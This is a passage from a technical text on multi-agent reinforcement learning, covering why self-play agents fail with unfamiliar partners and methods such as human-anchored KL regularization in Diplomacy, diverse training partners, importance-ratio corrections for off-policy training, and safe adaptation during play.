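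No test that relies on ordinary play can detect this. Log loss and likelihood ratios will not distinguish the two models, and games with checkpoints, unfamiliar agents or people help only if they include the decisive situation. A trained attacker can steer the game into that situation and reveal how badly the agent would do if its opponent refused, but not whether real opponents would refuse. Whether the attacker reveals even this much depends on its reward. In the ultimatum game, an attacker rewarded for its own points would accept 0.05 because refusing would earn it nothing, so the test would miss the risk.

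The agent can instead try to create the decisive situation on purpose, at low stakes, which random moves did by chance in the experiments by Albrecht and colleagues. But Clifton points out that agents sometimes act to hide their private information. A responder that benefits from seeming tough has a reason to refuse small test offers too, even if it would accept an offer when the stakes are high.

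## Methods that limit the drift

A developer who finds that an agent misjudges unfamiliar players can change its training or let it adjust during play. The main training methods push the agent's play closer to recorded human play, add more kinds of partner, or correct for the age of recorded games. Each method corrects a different error, so the right choice depends on the error and the available data.

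### Why self-play alone failed in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. An attack often needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they must work out each other's intentions from their moves.

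*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, DORA averaged 87 percent over 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player game, where equally good players average 14.3 percent, one DORA averaged 11.0 percent against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent based on human games. One SearchBot against six DORAs averaged only 1.1 percent.

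DORA was very strong in games against copies of itself and slightly below average in other games. It also did badly against a second DORA trained from a different random seed. When one copy from one run played six copies from the other, it scored 7.5 or 3.2 percent, depending on which run the single copy came from.

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the need to coordinate. If two players attack a third, they must agree on which unit moves and which supports it, because a support order works only if it matches the move exactly. Either choice can become a convention. Equilibrium play protects a player in two-player zero-sum games, but that protection doesn't extend to seven players, even though the total score is still fixed.

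An agent whose networks were first trained on human games developed different habits. It scored 36.3 percent against six SearchBots but only 3.2 percent against six DORAs.

### Anchoring the policy to human play

Starting from human play does not stop an agent from drifting away from it later. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, therefore add a lasting penalty. They first train a network to imitate people, which becomes the anchor policy. If *Q*(*a*) is the value of action *a*, the agent then maximises

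$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(a)}.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the agent's policy to the anchor, and λ sets how much it counts. The best policy is

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{anchor}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the anchor as the prior, so an action that the anchor never takes keeps a probability of zero, no matter how valuable it is.

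Suppose people choose the first of two moves with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, and their estimated values from self-play are 1 and 2. The second move works only if the partner recognises it, and people do not, so it is worth 0 with them.

| λ | First move | Second move | Average with copies | Average with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
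| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

A large λ protects the agent when self-play has overvalued a move. But if the move is as good with people as it was in self-play, the same λ makes the agent repeat a human mistake two times out of three.

Imitation without search produces weak players. Jacob and colleagues' strongest chess imitation network is rated hundreds of points below the players it imitates. Adding a search that approximates this trade-off raised the network's accuracy at predicting those players' moves from 53.2 to 54.3 percent. In Go, accuracy rose from 57.8 to 58.5 percent. With some settings, the network with search won more than 90 percent of games against the network alone and still predicted human moves better, probably because people plan ahead too.

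### Diplodocus and its range of opponents

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) draw λ from a probability distribution in a method called DiL-piKL, described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Each value represents a type of player, whereas with a single λ, all players are equally attached to human habits. Scores in Diplomacy run from 0 to 1, so a player with λ = 0.1 stays close to human habits, while one with λ = 0.0001 is almost free to maximise its score.

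On each turn, their agent Diplodocus chooses its orders in three steps.

1. A network proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player.
2. The program simulates many rounds of choices. In each round, it draws a λ for every player, calculates that player's policy and samples an action. The results update the average value of every action.
3. Diplodocus picks its own action using a low λ, usually 0.0001.

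The agent thus expects others to play like people of varying skill, while it plays more freely itself. Training uses the same procedure and keeps the human anchor fixed throughout.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Every game had one agent and six people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. The tournament also included DORA and BRBot, which was trained to play the best response to the imitation network. Each agent played 50 games. The table also gives scores from separate games against a mixed group of other agents.

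| Agent | Score among agents | Score among people | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors in the games with people are 3 to 4 points, so Diplodocus's lead over DORA is fairly clear, but its lead over BRBot could be chance. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is clearer in the games among agents. A likely reason for the gap is that BRBot learned to exploit blunders that the imitation network makes but people rarely do.

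The comparison also supports keeping the penalty throughout training. An agent that started from human play but trained without the penalty scored 15 percent among the agents, and its moves became less like people's as training went on.

Anchoring needs human records, sometimes a great many. The chess networks learned from about 10 million games for each band of player ratings, and the Go network from about 73,000 professional games. A new product has no such records. An anchor also represents only the people who produced the records, so a network trained on experts may predict beginners badly. Where records are missing, written rules can sometimes replace them, as in the Hanabi network that Chirra and colleagues anchored to a program. (Keeping human examples in the training data is a different safeguard, which preserves rare moves but doesn't limit how far the policy strays.)

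### Training with many kinds of partner

Population methods train an agent to recognise its partners' private conventions, whereas off-belief learning is meant to prevent such conventions from forming. The developer first produces a varied set of partners, then trains an agent with memory to do well with all of them. The simplest way to vary the partners is to train each one from a different random seed. Fictitious Co-Play adds earlier checkpoints from each run as less skilled partners. Other methods reward partners for acting less predictably or for being incompatible with each other.

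*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* creates variety by giving partners places to avoid. In this method, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, pick a state that came up in earlier games and penalise the partner for coming near it. If *s*′ is the next state and *b* the blocked one, the partner's reward becomes

$$\tilde R=R-\alpha\,\frac{1}{\lVert s'-b\rVert+\epsilon},$$

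where α sets the size of the penalty and ε prevents division by zero. The partner still has to complete the task, so it finds another way to do it. The main agent trains half the time with these partners and half with copies of itself. It receives the normal reward and isn't told which state is blocked.

Kang and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked and in a game where four agents must reach four different destinations. The table shows cross-play scores between seeds. Scores in the destination game are on a different scale.

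| Game or kitchen layout | Ordinary self-play | Best other method | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four destinations | 77.4 | 236.3 | 957.2 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 160 |

In the destination game, agents from every method scored above 940 in self-play, so they had learned the task and failed only at coordinating with unfamiliar partners. State blocking also worked best with human partners. Forty participants played one-minute rounds of Overcooked with agents from each method, and the agents trained with state blocking scored highest on all five layouts, collided least and received the best ratings.

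Kang and colleagues tuned their method separately for each environment, which may have widened its lead. Both games also let every agent see everything. Blocking a state changes the route a partner takes, but it is less clear that it would change what a partner means by a hint, so the results may not carry over to games like Hanabi.

### Partners that can adapt too

An agent trained only with fixed partners learns to follow their convention, even a poor one, because no training partner ever changed convention. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) adds partners that can switch between some conventions but not all.

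1. They train many agents by self-play and pair them with each other. Agents that score similarly with the same partners count as following one convention.
2. For each adaptive partner, they select several conventions at random and train it to follow whichever of them its teammate uses.
3. They train the final agent with both the fixed and the adaptive partners.

The final agent learns to try a better convention first and to switch to its partner's if the partner doesn't follow. The table covers games where every convention has a different value, and each column compares the final agent with whichever of seven other agents scored best in that column. Scores are normalised averages over five training runs.

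| Game | Fixed partners, ConventionPlay | Fixed partners, best other | Adaptive partners, ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing matching actions | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Building an object together | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

In the building game, the other agents often got stuck because each waited for the other to commit first. Sriraman and colleagues report that ConventionPlay gains 10 to 50 percent with adaptive partners and loses 0 to 5 percent with fixed ones. The loss with fixed partners was larger in a version of the building game where only some conventions were better than others. ConventionPlay scored 74.3 in that version, and the best other agent scored 81.3.

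ConventionPlay uses up rounds testing its partner. In the matching game, it spent three to six rounds trying to move a partner away from the worst convention, while most other agents followed the partner within three. In a short game, that delay could outweigh the benefit. The same procedure generated the adaptive partners used in training and those in the table, which favours ConventionPlay, though it also led with hand-written adaptive partners.

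### Diversity has to cover the right partners

Adding partners helps only if they behave like those the agent will meet. The destination game has 24 ways to assign four agents to four destinations. If each self-play run were equally likely to settle on any of them, ten runs would include a particular assignment with probability 0.35, and 100 runs with probability 0.99. But self-play reaches some assignments more often than others. If it produces the convention people use in only one run in 1,000, then 100 runs will include it with probability 0.10.

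Sriraman and colleagues correct part of this imbalance by training on each convention equally often, regardless of how many agents follow it. In a game where self-play strongly favoured some conventions, this improved the score by up to 40 percent. But the method can't add a convention that no run has found, and equal weighting is still a guess about how often future partners will use each convention.

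Irrelevant variety among training partners can hurt performance. Kang and colleagues normally avoid blocking essential states, such as the place where a cook picks up a plate. When they chose blocked states uniformly instead, the cross-play score on Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 119, presumably because the main agent spent much of its training with partners that could hardly cook. The score without any blocked partners was 38, so even poorly chosen variety helped considerably.

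### Correcting for old recordings

The ratio that PPO and IMPALA use when they learn from old recordings is called the importance ratio:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

If the new policy makes a move twice as often, the recorded move counts double. The weight of a whole game is the product of its ratios. The opponent matters too, so let σ be the probability of each observation given the opponent's policy and the rules. The full correction for a trajectory τ is

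$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{old}}(\tau)}=\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)}\;\prod_t\frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)}{\sigma_{\text{old}}(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)}.$$

Training algorithms normally calculate only the first product, which is enough if the opponent stays the same. For a new opponent, the developer also needs that opponent's policy, but usually doesn't know it.

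In the bargaining game, 90 percent of training opponents yield to a high demand, but only 20 percent of people do. A developer who knew both figures could weight each recorded success by 0.2/0.9 and each refusal by 0.8/0.1. The average value of a high demand would then fall from 72 to the correct 16. The developer can't calculate these weights without the figure for people. The method also fails if no training opponent ever refused, because there are then no refusals to reweight.

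Even when the developer knows all the probabilities, the weights soon become extreme. If the ratio is 1.1 for each of 50 moves, the game's weight is 1.1<sup>50</sup>, or about 117, while a ratio of 0.9 gives a weight of about 0.005. A few games then dominate the average, which makes the estimate very noisy.

Developers therefore limit the ratios. PPO does so by clipping. If *A* measures how much better an action turned out than expected, PPO maximises the average of

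$$\min\left(\rho A,\;\text{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\right).$$

With ε = 0.2, making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as it was in the recording brings no further gain. Truncation caps the ratio at a limit *c*. *LlamaRL* (2025), a system for training large language models, uses a *c* between 2 and 10. A low limit makes the estimate steadier but biases it, because the estimate no longer fully reflects the new policy.

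### How old can the data be?

For a language model, each "move" is a token (a word or part of one), so an answer can contain thousands of ratios. Recent experiments mostly train models on mathematics problems and measure reuse by the number of updates made on each batch of answers. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. *BAPO* (2025) reports that older data make a model's choices lose variety faster and make training less stable.

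In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) made 1,024 updates per batch instead of the usual 4. This lowered ordinary GRPO's accuracy by 4.0 to 9.1 points on five models. Its clipping discarded much of the useful information in the old answers. Allowing probability ratios up to 5 restored fast early learning, but training later collapsed.

They traced the collapse to low-scoring answers. Training makes such an answer less likely, until the new model would almost never write its opening words. The ratios of the later tokens can still look normal, because each compares only that token's probabilities and leaves out the product of the ratios before it. Training therefore keeps making large updates for text that the new model would almost never reach. Removing only the tokens that had become extremely unlikely did not prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens after them did.

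In the final method, the program ignores a low-scoring answer once any of its tokens is less than 1/10,000 as likely as before. With this rule and the wider limit, training on 1,024 updates per batch matched or beat ordinary GRPO on four of the five models. It was also about 1.5 times as fast. New data still helped. For one model, accuracy after 4,096 updates was 48.0 percent with four batches and 45.7 percent with one.

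*Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) also reports that existing methods degrade or collapse on very old data. Its method leaves out the tokens with the most extreme ratios. In tests on six models, this method matched the results of fresh data using answers at least 256 updates old. So old data are much less harmful than they first seem if the algorithm handles extreme ratios well.

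In these experiments, a model answers questions and a program checks the answers. There is no opponent, so the results show only that developers can correct for changes in the model itself. In self-play between copies, developers could in principle correct for changes in the opponent too, since they have both versions of its policy. But the weights could become very large. If the current policy were 1.1 times as likely as the old one to make each move, a game with 50 moves on each side would have a weight of nearly 14,000. The correction would also adjust the recorded games only to match play against the current copy, which may differ from an unfamiliar opponent as much as the old copy did.

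### Adapting during play

An agent can also update its beliefs about its actual opponent during play. But an opponent who knows this can choose its moves to mislead the agent.

In the bargaining game with two openings, a yielding opponent can open firmly twice so that the agent demands 50 points instead of 80, which leaves the opponent with 50 instead of 20. The agent's update was correct for the opponents it trained with, which bluffed only 30 percent of the time.

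In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can win every round against an agent that always plays the best response to past moves. The agent can limit this risk by following its prediction only 30 percent of the time and choosing a move at random otherwise. On average, it then wins 0.3 points per round from someone who always plays rock, and loses at most 0.3 to someone who predicts it perfectly.

*Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* applies the same idea to the agent's model of its opponent. Macheng Shen and Jonathan How start with a set of five robust opponent policies trained in advance, as a stand-in for equilibrium play. They then look for an opponent model σ that minimises

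$$D(\sigma,\text{robust set})-c_1\log P(\text{observed moves}\mid\sigma)-c_2\,S(\sigma),$$

where *D* measures the difference from the robust set and *S* is the model's score against the agent. The first term acts as the prior, and the second fits the model to what the opponent has done. The third makes the model look for weaknesses in the agent, which then trains against the model and learns to fix them.

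The test used simulated robots whose joints are divided between two players, one trying to move the body forward and the other backward. The agent observed ten games against a new opponent. While it adapted, a second opponent was training to exploit its changes. In the table, an adaptation score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained directly against the new opponent, and 0 means it did no better than one trained only against the robust set. The scale is reversed for resistance to the second opponent.

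| The agent trains against | Swimmer, adaptation | Swimmer, resistance | Ant, adaptation | Ant, resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new opponent itself | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The robust set only | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| A model without the first term | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| The full model | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

Without the pull towards the robust set, the agent adapted slightly better but became even easier to exploit than one trained directly against the new opponent. The full model kept most of the resistance to exploitation and gained half or more of the possible adaptation. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Shen and How chose the weights of the terms using results against the same two opponents. The agent also needed tens of millions of simulated steps to respond to the ten games, so it adapts between matches more than during one.

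An agent can stay near a safe strategy only if the game has one, such as equilibrium play in a two-player zero-sum game or a demand of 50 in the bargaining game. In a game like the four destinations, no fixed choice works with every partner, so the agent can't avoid the risk of guessing wrong.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | Error it reduces | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
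| Human anchor | Records of people playing | Moves that people don't understand or expect | Mistakes in the records, and people unlike those recorded |
| Diverse partners | A simulator and enough computing power to train many partners | Expecting everyone to follow one convention | Conventions that no training partner follows |
| Importance ratios | The old policy's probability for each recorded action | Changes in the agent since the recording | A different opponent |
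| Adaptation during play | Informative moves before the important decision, and a safe strategy to stay near | A wrong belief about the current opponent | Deception, and decisions made before there is evidence |

If the system will play with people and good records of human games exist, the human anchor is the natural starting point, because it is the only one of the four methods that supplies direct information about people. Diplodocus shows that the anchor also works well with varied partners, since its range of λ values is in effect a population of more and less human-like players. Without records, a developer has to rely on varied partners and on adaptation, and should include some partners that can adapt. Any system that reuses old games should use importance ratios, but a developer shouldn't rely on them for protection against unfamiliar opponents.
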